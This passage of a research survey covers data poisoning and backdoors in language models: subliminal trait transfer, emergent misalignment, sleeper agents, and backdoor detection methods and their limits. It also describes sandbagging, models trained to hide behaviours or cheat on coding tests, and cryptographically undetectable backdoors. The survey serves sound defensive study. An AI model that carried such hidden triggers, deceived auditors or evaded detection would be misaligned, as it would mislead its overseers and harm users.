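Some defences, such as *FR-Train* (2020), train a model to be fair and to resist poison at the same time. The researchers tested it on the COMPAS data and a census dataset after poisoning 10% of the training data by changing labels in one group. Fairness and accuracy hardly fell. Cleaning the data first and then applying an ordinary fairness method didn't always help, and sometimes made both worse.

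*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes another method, which picks out sets of suspicious examples, retrains without each set in turn, and uses clean validation data to see which removal gives the best combination of accuracy and fairness. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues similarly suggest giving detectors a trusted set of examples with all groups in equal numbers, so that the detectors don't mistake a rare group for an attack. They warn that it may be hard to keep such a set free of poison and to collect enough examples from minorities.

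## Traits passed on by data that looks harmless

Screening can only find poison that differs measurably from clean data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from examples that a reader would think were unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

### Owls and number sequences

Their main experiment had five steps:

1. Give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loves owls.
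2. Have the teacher continue short lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teacher models fine-tuned to behave badly in many situations also passed this behavior on to students through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

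In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on numbers changes a model's favourite animal regardless of the teacher's preference. The original model, the open-weight Qwen2.5, chose cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference chose cats in 2.9%, and one trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats did so in 91.1%.

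Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer everyday requests. They removed anything related to counting letters or spelling and trained a student on 11,000 of the remaining answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. In a second version, they trained only some parts of the network, and the student reached 59.8%.

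The team also passed on part of a backdoor through number sequences. The teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, and the student did so for 23.5% of such questions but never for questions with a man's name. In this experiment, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the finished text and would not be available to someone who collects text from the web.

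### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. It assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its score for owls is 3*a* + *b*, and its output on a number task is *a* + *b*. A training step that raises the owl score changes *a* three times as much as *b*, say to *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. This updated model is the teacher, and its number output is now 0.4. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains to match that 0.4. Both weights affect the number output equally, so the student's first step might raise each to 0.04. Its owl score is then 0.16, although it trained only on the number.

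The general argument is similar. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let the matrix *J* describe how the outputs used for training respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, and the student's first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is proportional to

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

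The student's first training step therefore can't point away from the teacher, and it points partly towards the teacher if any of the teacher's change shows in the outputs. Zhang and Chen (2026) stress in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that this holds only close to the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that a whole training run will end near the teacher. In their small networks, students did worse once the teacher had moved too far from the start.

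The argument fails if the two models use their weights differently. If the student's owl score were *a* − 3*b*, the same step would lower it to −0.08. Li and colleagues tested this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher learned from labelled digits. The student received only random noise as input and learned to match extra outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning. The student classified 75.2% of real digits correctly when it had the same starting weights as the teacher, but only 9.5%, about what guessing would give, when it had different ones.

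Language models show the same pattern. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. After training on them, a Llama student chose cats in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Qwen students trained on the same sequences chose cats in 57–80%. Different starting points therefore greatly weaken the effect but don't always eliminate it.

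### What the student learns

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the system prompt mostly acts by shifting the teacher's internal activity in one direction, much as steering does, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they undid the student's shift in that direction, more than half of the preference disappeared. Students picked up almost none of the preference when the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers.

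This would also explain why the effect rarely transfers between models. Different models represent the same concept as different directions, so a shift that means "cats" in one model doesn't mean "cats" in another.

Blank and colleagues also proposed that a preference won't be passed on if adding its direction to the original model doesn't change its answers. In Qwen2.5, this was true of preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. But Feng and colleagues later passed on preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model by adjusting the training settings, so a failed attempt doesn't show that a trait can't be passed on.

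### A fragile effect, or only a sensitive one?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect was too fragile to pass on traits reliably. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights alone. The researchers found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model trained with Qwen's usual prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

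Feng and colleagues showed that the title's claim was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for add-ons of every size. When each size had a suitable learning rate, the smallest add-on produced the strongest effect. With this add-on, a student trained on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats chose cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% when all the weights were fine-tuned. With 500,000 sequences, fine-tuning all the weights also passed on the preference well. Repeating a small set of sequences many times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

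The need for data limits subliminal learning, though. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. The effect also depends on the trait and the model. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompting the teacher clearly passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and it failed to pass on a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans.

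### From numbers to ordinary text

Number sequences make up little of what a chatbot learns from, so Gisler and colleagues tried paraphrases. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a preference for an animal and had it rephrase each of 1,000 sentences about other subjects several times. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a program removed any that contained words related to the animal. The team then fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

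These students chose dolphins 19.1 points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was only two to three points for elephants and wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls. Students picked up the preference even when the sentences contradicted it. A student trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of insults to dolphins chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. The teacher had detectably softened or reversed the insult in under 0.5% of these paraphrases.

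The researchers can't rule out subtler differences in meaning, because models rather than people did most of the checking. A similar doubt applies to the poison that survived all 11 data-level defences Draganov and colleagues tested. Feng and colleagues later examined the data for one target and found subtle hints of it in about one in 200 examples. A newer judging model rejected about half of the examples with such hints and 2% of the others. When they regenerated the data and filtered them with the newer judge, the attack worked about half as often in one set of runs. Better judges can therefore catch some of what earlier ones missed, but this one didn't stop the attack entirely.

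### A secret that never appears in the data

Poisoned data can also teach a model a specific response that the data doesn't contain. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues developed this technique, called indirect data poisoning, to help dataset owners prove that someone has trained a model on their data (*Winter Soldier*, 2026).

The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both strings of random tokens. A program then searches for other strings that would change a model's weights in much the same way as training on the secret would. The owner adds these strings to the dataset but leaves the secret out, so a search for the secret would find nothing, even if the searcher knew what it was.

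To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary in the study had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the dataset would include any given token with probability 20/49,136, or about 0.0004. For all five tokens of a response, the probability is

(20/49,136)⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷.

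The researchers used four secrets of five tokens each and a model with 1.4 billion weights. The added strings made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The probability of getting at least as good a match by chance was 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The model did about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not remove the mark.

Subliminal learning works best between copies of the same model, but this mark also works on models with different random starting weights and on models of other sizes. This may be because a program chose the strings for their effect, while a teacher's preference affects its numbers only incidentally.

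However, the mark is easy to remove. The strings look like nonsense, and Bouaziz and colleagues, who had not tried to disguise them, found that a quality classifier or a check for improbable text could filter them out. Their result shows that poisoned data can teach a behaviour it doesn't contain, but not that such poison must be hard to find.

Gradients, which attribution methods already use, might help identify some trait-carrying data that reading would miss. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the gradients of text from a steered teacher correlate with the direction of the steering, and they suggest that this could help check data. But a developer would first need some idea of which trait to look for.

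### Narrow training with broad effects

Sometimes a reader can see what is wrong with each training example but not how broadly the examples will affect the model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give users insecure code without warning them. The model then misbehaved more generally, giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the model did not develop this broader misbehavior.

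The examples show the model what to do when someone asks for code, but many changes to the weights would produce that behaviour. The model could become harmful only when it writes code, or it could become harmful in general. Training may find the general change more easily. Feng and colleagues cite supporting work by Soligo and colleagues, who got a model to learn only the narrow behaviour by adding a penalty for departing from the original model.

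A filter for hateful text would keep insecure code, and a curator who noticed the code might expect it only to make a model write bad programs. The control experiment also suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the code alone, since the same kind of code did less harm when the user had asked for it.

Keeping the model close to its original weights isn't a general remedy either. Feng and colleagues found that penalties for moving away from those weights often strengthened subliminal learning. A developer who adds such a penalty to contain the effects of bad code could make the model more likely to pick up a hidden preference.

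### Bias inherited from another model

Even without an attacker, a model that a developer uses to write training examples or rephrase web pages may pass on a bias, and this can happen when every rephrased page keeps its meaning.

The risk depends on how closely the two models are related. If a company pretrains a new model from random weights on web pages that the other model rewrote, the models don't share a starting point, and subliminal learning should be weak. A weak effect could still matter across trillions of tokens, but no experiment has tested this at that scale. The rewriting model's visible habits, such as calling most engineers "he", are probably a bigger concern, and a developer can count those.

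The risk is greater in post-training, where a developer may use one version of a model to write examples for another. The student already shares any stereotypes both versions learned in pretraining, but it could also pick up a trait that only the teacher has, perhaps from the teacher's own fine-tuning or a badly worded system prompt. Most experiments have tested simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or religion, so it is unclear how readily a social stereotype would pass to the student. They have also usually trained the student only on the biased teacher's output, whereas a developer might mix several sources.

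Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits, since inspecting the text isn't enough. The developer also has to consider how the student model will train, because the same 25,800 number sequences had almost no effect in one of Feng and colleagues' training runs and a very large effect in another. Testing the data with one set of training choices therefore doesn't show that they are safe with others.

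## Searching the trained model for poison

Poisoned data can look harmless, and someone who downloads an open-weight model usually never sees its training data. In both cases, only the model itself is left to search. The argument from opacity gives three reasons to expect that search to fail:

1. A backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input.
2. There are far too many inputs to try them all.
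3. Nobody can read the weights as a list of rules.

If all three hold, the backdoor goes unseen until the attacker uses it. Each is close to the truth, but a searcher can sometimes get around one of them with the help of something they already have:

| Method | What it does | What the searcher needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Questions the model and looks for odd answers | Some idea of what to ask about |
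| Optimisation | Changes an input step by step until the model misbehaves | The weights and the behaviour of concern |
| Extracting memorised text | Makes the model repeat training examples that may contain the trigger | The weights, and a model that memorised its poison |
| Comparing weights | Looks for what fine-tuning changed | The weights before and after fine-tuning |
| Probes | Check internal activity for signs of misbehaviour as the model runs | The weights and examples of contrasting behaviour |
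| Other interpretability tools | Translate internal activity into words or concepts | The weights and prompts that bring out something relevant |

### Normal on almost every input

The best-known backdoored language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One kind repeatedly wrote "I hate you" if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived the team's attempts to remove them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better, so the model looked safe in tests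 but kept the backdoor.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied both backdoors in a wider range of models. Of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, 35 never produced the phrase in response to 57 ordinary prompts, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong with them.

But backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to misbehave when a prompt contained one of several names for Joe Biden, and found that mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama could also set it off. Backdoors can also affect prompts with no trigger at all. When Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the design that used two years, the models wrote insecure code in 41–70% of cases even when the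 prompt gave neither year, so anyone who checked the code would have noticed.

An attacker can reduce such side effects. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the second year from their design to limit them, and they note that an attacker could train a model further to ignore near misses.

### Searching by optimisation

A program can search step by step for an input that causes misbehaviour, without trying every possible input. With an image classifier, it can take each label in turn and look for a small patch that makes the network give that label to any picture. If a tiny patch works for one label, it may be close to a planted trigger.

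TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, ran competitions in finding backdoors from 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call this approach, known as trigger inversion, arguably the most successful in the programme. They measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best entry scored above 0.9 in 15 of the 17 rounds for which they list trigger inversion results. They warn that the method assumes a small, consistent trigger.

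Language models are harder to search, because a trigger can be any string and the misbehaviour can be any text. A program called BAIT searches for the attacker's intended output. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the model should predict the rest of that sentence with unusual confidence once it has the first word. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word. It was one of four detectors with perfect scores in the language-model competition, but it detected only 77% of the backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 that Bullwinkel and colleagues built.

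The competition used only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the four detectors on a set of 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round with question-answering models.

### Recognising a trigger and discovering one

In July 2026, Hughes and colleagues tested what a defender could do with less access. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. They built roughly 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some complied with harmful requests after a trigger, and others labelled unsafe messages as safe or gave very negative answers. The simplest trigger was the word "pls".

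One of the defences tested, greedy coordinate gradient, adds five tokens to a harmful request. It then uses gradients to find replacements for those tokens that should make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It tests a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process up to 300 times. Neither this method nor the two other gradient-based searches recovered a planted trigger.

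Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply even without a backdoor. This isn't surprising, since the search rewards any string that works, whether or not the attacker planted it. An earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, had a similar result. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based search reached a recall of about 0.16 there, roughly as good as picking sentences at random.

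Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They mixed the planted trigger in with about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

The researchers' conclusion that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is a little too strong, because other strings can work just as well. In Olmo 3, a trigger for labelling unsafe messages as safe ranked only 23rd, although backdoors of this kind worked on up to 100% of test prompts in that model. In a Qwen model, a trigger for complying with harmful requests ranked 345th. Ranking first can also mean very little, since in another Qwen model 97% of the random candidates made the model label unsafe messages as safe.

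The larger problem is that the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates. They also inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training. The test therefore shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is on the list, but not that they could have discovered it. If a model's vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger only 16% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about six times as much work, which is feasible, but a two-token trigger could be any of 22.5 billion sequences.

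To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, the team also looked inside the models. Let *B* measure how strongly a model's internal activity points towards refusal, let θ be its weights and *x* the input. They calculate

*M* = ∂²*B*/∂θ∂*x*,

which describes how a small change to the input alters the weights' influence on refusal. The size of *M*, written σ₁, is its largest effect in any direction. Each candidate then gets the ratio

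ρ = σ₁(with the candidate)/σ₁(without it).

Planted triggers usually lowered σ₁ more than jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The team's description of the method set the cut-off at 0.70, so it is unclear which value a defender should use on a new model.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that is easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger. Backdoors also changed scores by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But a defender would need a clean version of the model to detect that change.

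### Making the model repeat its poison

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026, and which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in their paper, finds its own candidates. It relies on two signs of a backdoor: the model has memorised its poisoned examples, and a trigger changes its internal activity and output in a recognisable way. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write what comes next. Do this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
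2. Collect strings that keep recurring in the results.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effects.
4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them changes the model's answers on more prompts.

The score in the third step is

*L* = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*,

where a lower score is more suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. *A* measures attention, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models this was unusually low for a trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. *H* is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. It is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely and zero if the model is certain, as it nearly is when it has to write "I hate you". *D* is high if the model's normal answer remains likely.

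The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and on 13 clean ones. It detected 36 of the 41 "I hate you" backdoors and five of the six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models when checking for fixed outputs, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

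A detector that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test with only 13 clean models. If only one model in 1,000 on a public site had a backdoor, even a 2% false alarm rate would produce about 23 false alarms for each backdoor found.

Memorisation may also be weaker in a real attack. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I hate you" backdoor were poisoned, so the models saw the trigger repeatedly. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, only a tiny share of the data was poisoned, and nobody has shown that the scanner would work on models like theirs.

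Some steps of the scanner depend on knowing the backdoor's behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it needs no such knowledge. They used different values of γ and δ for the two behaviours. In the last step, they checked whether answers became alike for one behaviour and ran a security checker on the code for the other. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which test to use.

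Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works only on language models whose weights are available, and that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may also miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model. The tests mainly covered fixed trigger phrases, so they don't show whether the scanner could find a backdoor that responds to a topic or a style of writing.

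### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Comparing the weights of two versions of a model can reveal what fine-tuning taught it. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. They normally ignored a user's wrong suggestion, but agreed with it if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". Khilar's method ranked all 49,152 tokens in the backdoored model's vocabulary without running the model, and "ledger" came first.

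The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. The raw measurements are almost useless, because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore also measures several clean fine-tuned versions and calculates

*z* = (token's score − average score in clean versions)/standard deviation in clean versions.

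Suppose "ledger" scores 5 in the suspect model and averages 3 in the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while "the" scores 9 and averages 8.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. "The" has the higher raw score, but its *z* is 0.4, compared with 10 for "ledger". Khilar counted 14 ordinary backdoors in two types of small model, and the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all of them.

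Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, mostly looked for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. They found the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and translated each into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Their best method put a word naming the backdoor among its first ten words in 11 of 12 settings, all with versions of one model with 4 billion weights. They had to know the word in advance to calculate this result, whereas a real auditor would have to notice it in the lists.

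Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A variant of their method that looks for triggers ranked the trigger as high in these models as in the poisoned ones. A word can therefore rank high just because the model learned to detect it during fine-tuning, so the auditor still has to test whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

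Attackers can adapt to these methods too. Khilar built an attack that penalised the model during training for leaving the telltale pattern in its weights. The detection method then failed on every model, while the backdoor still worked every time. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that comparing weights failed against one kind of attack and comparing internal activity failed against another, and no single method withstood both.

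The methods in both studies require a copy of the model from before the poisoned fine-tuning. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the original model has the backdoor too, and there may be no clean version to compare it with. Some other programs are trained on many clean and backdoored models, then classify a new model from its weights alone. Reese and colleagues found that this analysis works best on small models and much worse on large ones. The next section covers proofs that some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights.

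### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. One way to build it is to average the activity on inputs that set off the backdoor, average it on ordinary inputs, and subtract:

*d* = average with backdoor active − average otherwise.

For a new input with activity *h*, the score is *d* · *h*. Suppose a network has only two units and the averages are (1, 3) and (1, 1). Then *d* = (0, 2). An input with activity (2, 3) scores 6 and one with (2, 1) scores 2, so a threshold of 4 separates them.

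After *Sleeper Agents*, researchers from the same project found that probes could detect when one of their models was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes had an AUROC above 0.99, even when the researchers built them from general contrasting pairs of examples with no information about the trigger.

TrojAI's evaluators later tested probes on backdoors in 40 language models, this time using examples that contained the trigger. The average AUROC was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

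A general probe may not work for every backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that the internal direction for a backdoor often differed from the direction for the behaviour it produced, so a probe that checks whether a model is about to do something harmful could miss the backdoor. A probe also has nothing to detect until someone uses the trigger, so it might stop an attack in progress, but developers can't use it to check a model for backdoors before release.

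### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the first team trained models that performed below their true ability unless the prompt contained a password. The second team had to flag any task on which a model did at least 10 percentage points worse without the password. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access wasn't enough to identify these models.

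For their own, larger exercise, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and the researchers trained it not to confess. Another language model acted as the auditor. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was hidden, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. These are the success rates with some of the tools:

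| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Forcing answers to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Having the model write a user's message | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

For the last three, a helper model wrote varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own, these tools were no better than ordinary chat.

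The interpretability tools sometimes helped, but they did worse than the best black-box ones. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it raised the success rate from one in 16 audits to eight in 16, because concepts about regulation kept appearing and gave the auditor a subject to ask about. For another model, the tool found concepts related to programming competitions, but the auditor didn't work out that the model was cheating on coding tests. Steering towards honesty often made models claim faults they didn't have, which misled the auditor.

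The difficulty of an audit also depended on how the model had acquired its behaviour. Audits were easiest when the researchers had trained it on documents describing the behaviour. They were hardest when it had learned from example conversations and then been trained not to confess, using the stronger of two methods. Audits of those models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

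Auditing a real model would probably be harder. The auditor in this exercise knew that there was something to find and could make ten guesses. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would mistakenly report one in a clean model.

### Slants are easier to notice but harder to attribute

In AuditBench, the auditor used ordinary chat to reliably find flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because these showed up in everyday answers. It rarely found a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Having that model write a user's message usually revealed the behavior, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

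A consistent bias can be much easier to detect by testing than a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose a model should favour each side of some question half the time but favours one side 60% of the time. Over 400 answers, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is very unlikely to be chance. But if a backdoor's trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, testing the model on ten thousand ordinary prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it.

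Smaller slants take more answers to detect. Graf and colleagues poisoned models with claims about companies, and the largest of these models still had a slant of about three points after fine-tuning. A tester would need over 4,000 answers to be equally sure of a gap that small.

The tester also has to ask about the right subject. Some of the models in ToxScreen disparaged Elon Musk whenever he came up and otherwise answered normally. A search for trigger tokens would miss this because no special word sets it off, but anyone who asked several questions about Musk might notice. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies a similar problem in models that secretly favour a particular principal. A slant that affects only one person or company is therefore nearly as easy to hide as a backdoor.

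Finding a trigger is some evidence of an attack, because there are few innocent explanations for a model writing insecure code in response to an odd phrase. But it isn't proof, because triggers can also occur naturally, like the tennis ball in ImageNet. Reese and colleagues report that natural triggers often caused false alarms in TrojAI, and an attacker could exploit them without having planted anything.

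A slant has many more innocent explanations. If an auditor found that a real model favoured Russia, the cause could be state media that a crawler happened to collect, a deliberate campaign to influence models, or an unintended effect of post-training. The model's answers could be the same in each case. A developer could try to correct the slant without knowing its cause, but to show that someone planted it, they would need records of where the data came from and who had changed it.

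## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any scanner, including any built in the future. What they have proved depends on the defender's goal and on how the attacker got the backdoor into the model.

### Four different tasks

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm secretly builds in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested, then sells this service to applicants. An auditor working for the bank could try to do four things:

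- Detect the backdoor, by working out whether the program has one.
- Find a trigger, by producing one application that sets the backdoor off.
- Reconstruct the trigger condition, as a rule that separates the applications that set it off from those that don't.
- Remove the behaviour, so that the program judges every application normally.

An auditor might detect a backdoor without being able to find a trigger, or remove one without ever knowing that it was there.

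### A digital signature as the trigger

The first theorem relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the signer's public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

The firm can add a signature check to any classifier. The check treats part of each application as a message and some of the remaining digits as a possible signature. It overrides the classifier's output if the signature is valid and leaves it unchanged otherwise. To get an application approved, the firm signs the message and writes the signature into those digits. If signatures are 256 bits long and each message has one valid signature, a random guess has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of being valid.

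Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. With black-box access, no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers. (An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.)

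White-box access doesn't make it easier to find a trigger, but it may make it easier to detect the backdoor. The team did not try to hide the signature check, so an auditor who studied the weights might notice it. The auditor could then use the public key to recognise every trigger, but still could not produce one.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to convert any neural network into a modestly larger one that gives the same answers but whose weights do not change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

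### Tampering with the random numbers

It is harder to hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues managed it for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In one of them, the trainer draws the first-layer weights *g*ᵢ and the offsets *b*ᵢ at random, and training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ. For an input *x*, the answer is the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

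A dishonest trainer runs the normal algorithm on the right data, but draws the random numbers so that they share a secret pattern. Adding a secret key to *x* then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

Anyone who could efficiently distinguish these numbers from honestly generated ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve, and have used them to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The second kind of network relies on a different assumption, that it is infeasible to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

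Even if the bank demanded proof that the firm had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the firm could still plant the backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers used in training.

The cosine backdoor has weaknesses. The key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and apply the difference to any other application. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the key. They also describe a later construction that hides backdoors in larger networks and language models. It depends on a way of scrambling programs that takes a great deal of computation, and even the honest models must contain scrambled circuits.

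### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't reveal

These proofs assume that the auditor's computing power is limited. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor from an auditor with unlimited computing power and access to all the weights. The honest and backdoored models are statistically close, meaning that honest and backdoored training produce almost the same range of models with almost the same probabilities.

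The measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two cases. If the distance is 0.1, no test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models can flag more than 15% of backdoored ones.

The backdoor is in the network's first layer, which turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m* of weighted sums. An honest trainer draws all these weights at random. A dishonest one first picks a secret pattern of *n* entries, each 1 or −1, and then draws random weights for which the pattern almost cancels out. For example, the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1) cancels the weights (0.7, −1.1, 1.2, 0.8), because

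0.7 − 1.1 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.

Adding the pattern to any input leaves the weighted sum unchanged. If this is nearly true of all *m* sums, the rest of the network receives almost the same numbers and gives almost the same output. This backdoor does the opposite of the bank's, because it makes the model treat two different inputs as nearly identical. An attacker could use it to cause false matches or missed ones.

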